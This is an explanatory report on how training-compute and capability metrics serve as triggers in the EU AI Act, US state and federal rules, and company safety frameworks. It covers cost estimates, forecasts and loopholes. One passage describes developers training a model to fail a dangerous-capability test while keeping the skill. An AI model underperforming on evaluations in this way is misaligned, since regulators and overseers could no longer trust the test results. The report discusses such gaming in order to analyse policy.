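# How the choice of capability metrics shapes AI regulation and safety commitments

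## What a threshold metric does and which ones are in use

Several laws, and the safety policies of most leading AI companies, attach extra duties to only the most capable AI models. The duties range from notifying a regulator to protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and some policies go as far as requiring a company to stop development. To decide which models these duties apply to, lawmakers and companies choose a measurable quantity, the threshold metric, and a value at which a duty begins, the trigger. In the European Union's AI Act, for example, the metric is the amount of computation used to train a model, and the trigger is 10^25 arithmetic operations.

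Lawmakers worry about harms such as a model helping someone make a pathogen or break into a power company. Nobody can observe these harms before they happen, and some duties, like guarding the weights, do little good unless they start before training ends. Rules therefore have to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) divides the task into five decisions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric picks out those models, what value of the metric to use, and what to require of the models above it. These decisions depend on each other. For example, a ban may require a much better metric than a notification form does.

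### Inputs, abilities and effects

Some metrics measure what goes into a model. The main one is training compute, the total number of operations used in training, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers). The EU's threshold and the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the United States both use it. Spending is a closely related metric. Heim and Koessler estimate that computing costs about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP training run and about $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run, assuming optimistic 2024 rental prices and excluding staff and experiments.

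Other metrics measure what a trained model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A time horizon is the length of task a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A capability index combines many benchmark scores into one number. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. Predicting text is an ability only in a limited sense, since few people care about it for its own sake, but loss tends to fall as models get better at things people do care about.

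Other metrics measure a model's effects, meaning what changes when people have it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes one such test for biological weapons. Novices work through simulated versions of the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers measure how much the model raises the success rate. A company can also measure how much AI speeds up its own research.

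Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is loose. For example, loss can improve smoothly while a particular skill improves suddenly or, on some tasks, gets worse for a while. Compute is therefore, in their words, "a very crude proxy for risk". Tests of effects come much closer to measuring harm, but they still don't fully measure risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well everyone else can defend themselves.

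### Scrutiny, safeguards and halts

A crude proxy matters more when crossing the threshold has stricter consequences. If a harmless model crosses a threshold that only starts scrutiny, the developer spends some staff time filing a notification and running tests. The developer would lose a product over the same mistake if the threshold required a halt.

If a dangerous model falls below a scrutiny trigger, though, nobody may examine it closely enough to discover the mistake. This is a reason to set scrutiny triggers low and tolerate false alarms. It is harder to choose which way to err with triggers for safeguards or a halt, because a false alarm is expensive and a miss puts a dangerous model into use with too little protection.

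Heim and Koessler therefore want cruder proxies to trigger less burdensome and less final requirements. Compute would serve as an "initial filter", and capability tests would then determine which safeguards a model needs. Regulators in other fields already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts its ecological risk assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and only then does a fuller study. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must carry out risk assessments.

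The AI Act mostly fits the pattern. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", though the provider can try to rebut this. But crossing the threshold also requires the provider to mitigate risks and secure the model, which goes beyond scrutiny. Heim and Koessler respond that the codes of practice under the Act can vary those duties according to test results.

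### Frontier safety frameworks

Companies have mostly based their triggers on abilities and effects. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. The developer starts with a threat model, which describes a plausible way the AI could lead to severe harm. It uses the threat model to define a capability threshold, the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. It then commits to testing its models against that threshold and acting on the results.

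At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The policies of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia did not. Nine policies set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Amazon and xAI had capability thresholds but no conditions for halting development, while Nvidia had conditions for halting development but no capability thresholds. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, listed six signatories that had published no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

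These policies are no longer purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers how they define and assess their thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice asks its signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities.

A typical capability threshold is hard to measure because it is a written description, such as "the model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy a biological weapon." No test gives a yes-or-no result for that, so someone has to judge whether the combined test results meet the description. Under these policies, that person usually works for the developer. Magic and xAI relied heavily on benchmark numbers instead, which METR singles out as unusual.

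Testing to this standard is slow, so developers use their own filter first. In the common sequence described by the Frontier Model Forum, a developer can often stop if a new model scores consistently below an older one that it already judged safe. If not, testers check whether the model removes a specific bottleneck, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. They need the full simulation with human participants only if no bottleneck seems to remain. In practice the stages overlap, and a developer may run a human study early to check its assumptions about the bottlenecks.

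### How to count training compute

Compute has one big practical advantage over all this: anyone with two facts about a model can estimate it. The standard approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of training tokens (the word fragments it learns from). Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre with the same main title as Heim and Koessler's paper, explain where the 6 comes from. Running one token forward through the model costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice as much, or four operations. Two plus four is six.

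Meta published both numbers for its largest Llama 3.1 model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024): 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. So

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which matches the figure Meta reports and is nearly four times the EU's trigger. The formula leaves out some work that grows with the length of the training texts. Erben and colleagues put it back in and got 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more. For a threshold defined in powers of ten, that hardly matters.

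The answer can also be checked against the hardware, because total compute equals the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed actually achieved. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of roughly 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the middle of the range that Erben and colleagues give, the run would take about 67 days, which is consistent with their figure of two to four months for typical large runs. A developer that understated its compute by a factor of ten would have trouble reconciling that figure with its chip use.

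For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, *N* should count only the active parameters, because those determine how many operations the computers actually performed. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and 17 trillion training tokens. Counting active parameters gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the EU's threshold. Counting all 400 billion would give about 4 × 10^25, well over it. A reader who knows only a model's advertised size can therefore overestimate its training compute by a factor of thirty.

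### How an index combines benchmarks

According to *Interpreting ECI*, by the research group Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the leading models all score too high for the test to distinguish them. A trigger tied to a single benchmark would become outdated about as quickly. Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to avoid this problem, using a method it set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

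The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Suppose an old model took only an easy test, a new model only a hard one, and a third model both. The third model's two scores show how much harder the hard test is, so the other two models can be compared. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index reports that it joins 41 benchmarks in this way.

As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the statistical model gives each AI model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* (not the *D* of the compute formula) and a slope *α*. It then looks for the values that best fit all the known scores at once, using

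expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's example uses two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, with the same difficulty of 145.4. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI has the steeper slope, so it separates models near its difficulty very well but gives little information about the others. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed it by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

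This works well for tracking progress, but as a legal trigger it would have some odd properties, most of which Epoch AI acknowledges in its notes on the index. Because the fit uses all the data jointly, a model's value can shift when other models' results are added, so a model just under a limit could cross it without being changed. Specialised models can get low values despite being very strong in their field, so a limit could miss a model that is very capable in virology. Some scores come from developers, who may report only the flattering ones, though Epoch AI reduces their influence by including its own tests and independent leaderboards. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the method paper and some of its staff co-wrote it, but Epoch AI owns the index.

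### What a good metric needs, and Goodhart's law

A threshold metric should be valid, meaning that it rises and falls with the danger. It should be available early, ideally before training starts, and outsiders should be able to verify it. It should mean the same thing at every developer. It should also be hard to game, meaning that it is hard to change the measured value without changing what the metric is meant to track.

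Compute does well on most of these. A developer can work it out from the training plan, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. Its weak point is validity, which has been declining. Erben and colleagues note that models now gain a lot of capability from work after the main training run and from computing for longer when they answer, and the extra computing at that stage adds nothing to the training total. They still prefer compute to the alternatives for identifying frontier models. Heim and Koessler do too, but Lennart Heim co-wrote both studies, so they are not fully independent.

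Capability tests have roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They measure something closer to the danger, but they can't be run until there is a model to test. Small changes in a prompt can change the result, and showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder than showing that it has one. Outsiders also struggle to check the results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened a bad result. They conclude that properly verifying results requires access to confidential material.

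A metric with all five qualities would be desirable, but using a metric for control tends to make it less reliable. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that links between the money supply and the rest of the economy broke down after central banks began to use them to guide policy, and that the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. In *Goodhart's Law* (2018), a reposted account of the episode, he recalls telling a 1975 conference in Sydney, as a throwaway joke, that a pattern in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control.

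Applied to AI, the law implies that a metric can lose its validity once a rule depends on it. Researchers establish that a benchmark tracks dangerous ability at a time when nobody has a reason to score badly on it. If a high score then triggers an expensive duty, developers gain such a reason. They could train a model to fail the test while keeping the skill, or choose an easier test. Commercial pressure pushes the other way, because high scores attract customers. Compute is harder to game, since a developer that uses less of it with the same methods gets a worse model. Better methods lower the compute needed for a given ability, but Heim and Koessler count that as ordinary progress rather than evasion. It is a form of drift, a change over time in what a fixed threshold captures. Under either label, a regulator that checks only the 10^25 threshold would miss the resulting models.

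Improving one quality of a metric often weakens another. If testers publish a benchmark's questions, anyone can check a score, but the questions can end up in training data, a problem called contamination. If testers keep the questions secret, outsiders have to trust the result. Compute has a similar problem, because comparing developers requires exact counting rules, which can leave loopholes. When a developer builds one model out of several existing ones, Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the compute of the largest, because this is more practical. They acknowledge that a developer could then hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, though they had no evidence that this would become common.

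## The European Union's 10^25 line

The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sorts AI models partly by training compute. The provider of any general-purpose model (the company that puts it on the EU market) has some basic duties, such as documenting the model and having a copyright policy. If the model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, the law presumes that it poses "systemic risk". The provider must then also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. Open-source developers whose models cross the threshold also lose their exemption from several of the basic duties.

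### How a model ends up in the top class

The Act uses training compute as a proxy for a vaguer legal standard. Under Article 51, a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Proving that a new model meets this definition would take a lot of testing and argument, but the Act presumes that a model does if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

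Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs and reserve the chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main run begins. A provider may therefore have to notify the Commission before there is any model to test. If the estimate is below 10^25, the provider must keep counting compute for as long as it develops the model.

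The provider can contest the presumption in the same notification by arguing that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The provider carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The evidence would mostly be benchmark results, or forecasts of them, showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission won't accept good safeguards as a reason for exemption. In its view, safeguards help the provider meet its duties but don't change whether the model itself is dangerous.

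The Commission can also place a model below 10^25 FLOP in the class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the types of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and market reach. The law presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model. Under recital 111, the Commission should assess these criteria as a whole. A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

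The obvious use for this power is to designate a specialised model that is dangerous for its size. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for designating ESM3, a model that designs proteins. ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold, but Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of an input or output type that the Commission should consider. However, designation applies only to general-purpose models, and under the Commission's criteria a model usually has to produce language, images or video to count as one. The Commission lists models built only for chess or weather as outside the rules. Anyone who wants ESM3 designated must first show that working with proteins amounts to "a wide range of distinct tasks".

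### How negotiators arrived at the number

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, regulated AI systems according to their use, for example in screening job applicants, and had no compute threshold. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the law was still being negotiated. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, models like it led lawmakers to add a parallel set of rules for general-purpose models, with compute thresholds to identify them. CERRE considers this a significant shift from the law's original technological neutrality.

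The new rules nearly failed in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for the models themselves. In a joint paper, they called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", without sanctions at first, and for the law to focus on applications. They worried that heavy rules would hold back European developers who were just starting to compete.

Mistral AI, a Paris start-up then less than a year old, had been asking for much the same thing. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly for regulating products instead of the models underneath them. Cédric O, a former French junior minister for digital affairs, was one of the company's advisers and shareholders. The German developer Aleph Alpha lobbied for a similar approach. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, later argued that the two start-ups' campaign had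 also served the large American companies.

Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. It kept the binding duties but reserved the heavier ones for a small top tier, and it let providers use a code of practice to show that they complied. The three governments had opposed any binding rules for models. Their campaign helps explain why the top tier is narrow, but it does little to explain why the figure is 10^25.

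If lawmakers wanted a power of ten that separated the few leading models from the rest, 10^25 was the only one available at the end of 2023. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) used Epoch AI's database to count the models above each power of ten at that time. Nineteen were above 10^24 FLOP, four were above 10^25 and none was above 10^26. The largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. When the deal was announced, the Commission expected the threshold to cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Gemini.

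The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) later gave the same explanation, saying the aim was to capture "the most advanced models", which at that point came from a handful of companies. Erben and colleagues said only that this was "likely" the purpose. The figure reflected the leading models of 2023, and nobody had shown that danger begins at 10^25 FLOP.

### What counts towards the total

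The Act requires providers to add up the "cumulative" compute used for training, but what that includes is open to dispute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, settle much of the question. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

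The guidelines also set a lower threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission's indicator is that the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The draft had used 10^22, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Commission raised it after deciding that the smallest models among its reference examples were academic projects and did not represent what the Act should cover.

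The 10^23 FLOP figure is an attempt to translate a recital in the Act that treats models as general-purpose if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data. The Commission looked at eight models of roughly that size and found that training them took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. One had only 600 million parameters but exceeded the threshold because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The threshold is only an initial indicator, so a system that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train.

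Compute generally counts toward the 10^25 threshold if it contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used for the main training run, fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. Compute used to generate samples that the developer later discards also counts. Safety testing does not count, nor does exploratory research that produces only knowledge for the staff.

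Suppose a company plans to train a model with 250 billion parameters, all of them active, on 6 trillion tokens. The model will then generate 4 trillion tokens of worked solutions to practice problems, and the company will keep the best tenth for more training. Training takes six operations per parameter for each token, as in the formula from the previous section, and generation takes two.

| Work | Calculation | FLOP | Counts? |
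|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 6 × (2.5 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^12) | 9.0 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Writing the solutions | 2 × (2.5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^12) | 2.0 × 10^24 | Yes, including the discarded 90% |
| Training on the tenth it keeps | 6 × (2.5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^11) | 0.6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Exploratory research and safety tests | assumed | 3.0 × 10^24 | No |

The total is 1.16 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company must notify the Commission. It would report 1.2 × 10^25, since the Commission asks for two significant figures. If it could leave out the discarded solutions, the total would be 9.8 × 10^24 and it would not have to notify. If it had downloaded the same solutions from a public dataset, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24, also under the threshold, because the compute used to generate public synthetic data doesn't count. The model would be equally capable in all three cases.

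The guidelines allow estimates to be off by up to 30%. A company that honestly calculates 9.6 × 10^24 could have used as much as 1.25 × 10^25 and still comply. Providers can also choose their estimation method. Erben and colleagues had recommended requiring both the parameter-based and the hardware-based calculation, so that the regulator could compare them. They also suggested investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute.

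Many companies adapt someone else's model instead of training their own. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the adaptation used more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, that means more than 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 2.6 trillion tokens of additional training. If the original model is in the systemic-risk class and the company can't find out or estimate its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

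Few adaptations come close to this. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) plots three families of fine-tuned models, all of which used less than 10% of the original compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet its criterion and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking". For now, the rule mainly reassures smaller companies that they can fine-tune a large model without inheriting its maker's obligations.

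### A growing number of models above it

The threshold has not changed, while training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year. Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would cross it by starting from the total compute available for AI and working down to individual models.

They had two estimates of the total's annual growth, a factor of 3.4 and a factor of 6.3. They gave the lower one three times as much weight, which produces a median of about 4.1. They assumed that 40% of the total goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest serves users or goes into research.

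Kumar and Manning next divided the training compute among models of different sizes. Between 2017 and 2023 the split was surprisingly regular, with about 90% going to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest and most of the rest to models in the next factor of ten down. They assumed this would continue, and varied the largest model's share of compute between roughly 5% and 50%. That share matters a lot, because a small one leaves room for many developers to train at that scale. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, each time drawing random models of each size until the compute ran out.

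| | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 31 (23–39) |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The table shows the medians in Kumar and Manning's forecast, with 90% intervals in brackets. They expect between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, up from four when negotiators chose that threshold. The number added each year also grows, from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028, based on the differences between medians.

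Kumar and Manning tested the method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside the predicted intervals. I would give this little weight as evidence of the forecast's accuracy, because they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which included the years it was tested on.

There are better reasons to take the forecast seriously. Its simulated total for the end of 2024 was 23 models, and Epoch AI had found 24. By April 2025 the actual count was about 30. The database also leaves out obscure models, which biases the medians downwards, but the forecast covers models released anywhere in the world, and some of them will never reach the EU market. Erben and colleagues made their own projection for dates up to August 2026, with intervals ranging from 25 to 2,007 models. The number of models is clearly rising, but the estimates are too uncertain to plan a regulator's staffing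 around a particular figure.

This growth undermines the threshold's original purpose. High-impact capabilities are by definition those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects that level to rise over time, but the compute figure doesn't rise with it. By 2028 a model trained with just over 10^25 FLOP could be hundreds of times smaller than the largest. Its provider would have a good case for exemption but would still have to make it, and the Commission would have to review it.

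### More capability below it

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance at predicting text halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. If that rate had continued, performance that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 three years later. The plausible range gives figures from about 7 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^24, all far below the threshold.

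Erben and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, as an example of the trend toward training capable models with less compute. It has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the standard formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. Its developer reported results close to those of GPT-4o, whose training compute Kumar and Manning estimate at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues still think that compute has been growing faster than efficiency, though they acknowledge high uncertainty. Measuring efficiency properly would require repeating enormous training runs with one change at a time, which hardly anyone can afford.

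In February 2025, Pistillo and Villalobos identified four more specific ways for a capable model to stay below a compute threshold. The Commission's guidelines, issued five months later, deal with some of these better than others.

Fine-tuning can improve a model that starts out just under the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos found a statistically significant gain of about 2% once fine-tuning reached 14.4% of the original compute, and they proposed counting fine-tuning that exceeds 15%. They were mainly worried about American rules. In the EU, a provider's own fine-tuning counts from the first operation, but outside companies can use up to a third of the original compute before theirs counts.

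A developer can also use an existing model as a teacher, for example through distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the outputs of an older and often larger one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that such methods can reduce the compute needed by up to a factor of ten, and they want regulators to adjust for this. A distilled model that took 2 × 10^24 FLOP might then count as 2 × 10^25. The Commission instead explicitly excluded the compute used to train the teacher. If the teacher generates private training data for the new model, the compute used to generate it does count, but this is usually much less than the compute used to train the teacher.

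Model expansion means adding parameters to a trained model and continuing to train it, which takes less compute than training a big model from scratch. The estimated saving is between 20% and 76%, so a fair correction would multiply the reported compute by between 1.25 and 4.2. The guidelines require developers to include the compute behind any weights they build on, including when they merge the weights of several models. This stops developers from resetting the count to zero by starting from an old model, but the guidelines don't correct for the saving.

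Heavier inference, meaning more computing when the model answers, is the hardest to deal with. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, spending 100 to 1,000 times more compute on inference than would normally be efficient can make up for roughly 100 times less training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, calls this structurally different from the other methods because it requires no extra training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos want thresholds to take inference into account. It is difficult to see how a provider could account for it before training, when it doesn't know how its customers will use the model, and with open weights it may never find out.

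The proposed corrections also rely on estimates of savings that, Pistillo and Villalobos concede, come from experiments that weren't designed to measure them. If a provider could multiply its compute total by either 1.25 or 4.2, the total would no longer be easy to calculate or check, and that ease was the main reason for using compute.

### Whether to move the number

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires it to adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, when this is necessary for the figure to "reflect the state of the art". The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it because it makes computing cheaper. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that there is no formula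 for adjusting the threshold automatically.

Erben and colleagues advised raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They think it should cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because a regulator can properly examine only a limited number. Lowering it to account for more efficient algorithms would cover large numbers of old systems, so they would instead rely on the Commission's power to designate efficient but dangerous models.

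Raising the threshold to 10^26 would hold down the number of covered models for about two years, according to Kumar and Manning's median estimates. They expect 47 models above 10^26 by the end of 2027, almost the same as the 45 above 10^25 at the end of 2025. Tying the threshold to the largest existing model would work for longer, because a steady 14 to 16 new models a year would fall within a factor of ten of that model. However, developers would find it harder to plan, and Erben and colleagues warn that leading companies could time their disclosures to move the threshold. A relative threshold would also miss efficient models like DeepSeek-V3. Raising the number makes sense only if the Commission is willing to designate models below it, which requires staff and can lead to disputes.

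The threshold has not changed so far. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act that came later that year, did not change Article 51. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25, and in September Ansari listed the same figure as in force.

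The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Failure to notify is itself a ground for a fine. Four months is too short to show whether these powers make the threshold effective, especially as models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission still depends on compute figures that providers report themselves. Ansari found no independent technical mechanism in the EU for checking those figures or for discovering a training run that a developer never declared.

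## The 10^26 line in the United States

American lawmakers chose the same metric as the EU but set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. Most of the rules that contained this threshold are now gone, and as of December 2026 it remains mainly in state law.

| Instrument | Trigger | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | More than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data is mainly biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
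| California SB 1047 (2024) | More than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million, or fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million | Write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, undergo audits | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| AI Diffusion rule (January 2025) | More than 10^26 operations, for models with unpublished weights | Get a licence before exporting the weights, with exceptions for some allies | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
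| California SB 53 (September 2025) | More than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish model reports and report incidents; large companies must also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (December 2025) | Originally more than 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs; since March 2026, the same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

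Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank comparison of the three states.

### Where the number came from

The figure appeared in July 2023 in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and 23 co-authors. The paper called for government safety standards for the most capable models, and an appendix discussed how a law could define those models. One simple option was to cover every foundation model trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP. The co-authors included several people from OpenAI and others from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Cohere. The paper noted that its authors did not necessarily agree with all of it.

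Less than four months later, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, calls it the first working example of a compute threshold. The White House didn't explain the number in the order, so it's unclear whether it came from the earlier paper. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* names former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among those who recommended the number.

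The order required companies to report on their models but not to hold any back. A company planning a training run above the threshold had to tell the government about it, describe how it protected the weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was a thousand times lower and would have covered ESM3, the protein model from the previous section.

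Companies also had to report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would need about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, so the government could learn about the hardware for a large run as well as the run itself.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Five days earlier, the Commerce Department had published the AI Diffusion rule, which set a stricter requirement at the same threshold. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted open-weight models, since anyone could already download them, and closed models less capable than the best open one. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

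### What 10^26 FLOP costs

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, converted both thresholds into dollars in 2024 in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*. The calculation is

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour,

where peak speed is in operations per second and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Clark assumed Nvidia H100 chips with a peak speed of 2 × 10^15, 40% utilisation and a bulk rental price of $2 an hour. Each chip then performs 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 34.7 million chip-hours and costs about $69 million. Clark then added half again for bugs and hardware failures, which brought the total to $104 million.

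The peak speed depends on the number format. Clark assumed 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes about twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers that many developers have used. The first three rows below are Clark's, and the others use different assumptions.

| Chip and number format | Peak speed (operations per second) | Utilisation | Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^25 | Cost of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
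| H100, 8-bit | 2 × 10^15 | 40% | $2.00 | $6.9 million | $69 million |
| H100, 8-bit, with 50% added for failures | 2 × 10^15 | 40% | $2.00 | $10.4 million | $104 million |
| A100 (an older chip), 16-bit | 3.12 × 10^14 | 60% | $0.80 | $11.9 million | $119 million |
| H100, 16-bit | 1 × 10^15 | 40% | $2.00 | $13.9 million | $139 million |
| Hypothetical chip twice as fast as the H100 at the same price, 8-bit | 4 × 10^15 | 40% | $2.00 | $3.5 million | $35 million |

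At 2024 prices, the computing for a training run of 10^26 FLOP therefore cost around $100 million, and for one of 10^25 FLOP closer to $10 million. Clark thought few companies had spent $100 million on a single run but many had spent more than $10 million, and he predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected.

### SB 1047 and its cost test

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The first version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The second clause was meant to account for better algorithms, so the bill would still cover a model that matched this performance with a tenth of the compute.

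But this meant smaller companies would gradually come under the law as training became more efficient. Developers would also struggle to predict how well their models would perform. Wiener later dropped the clause and added a cost test, so the bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

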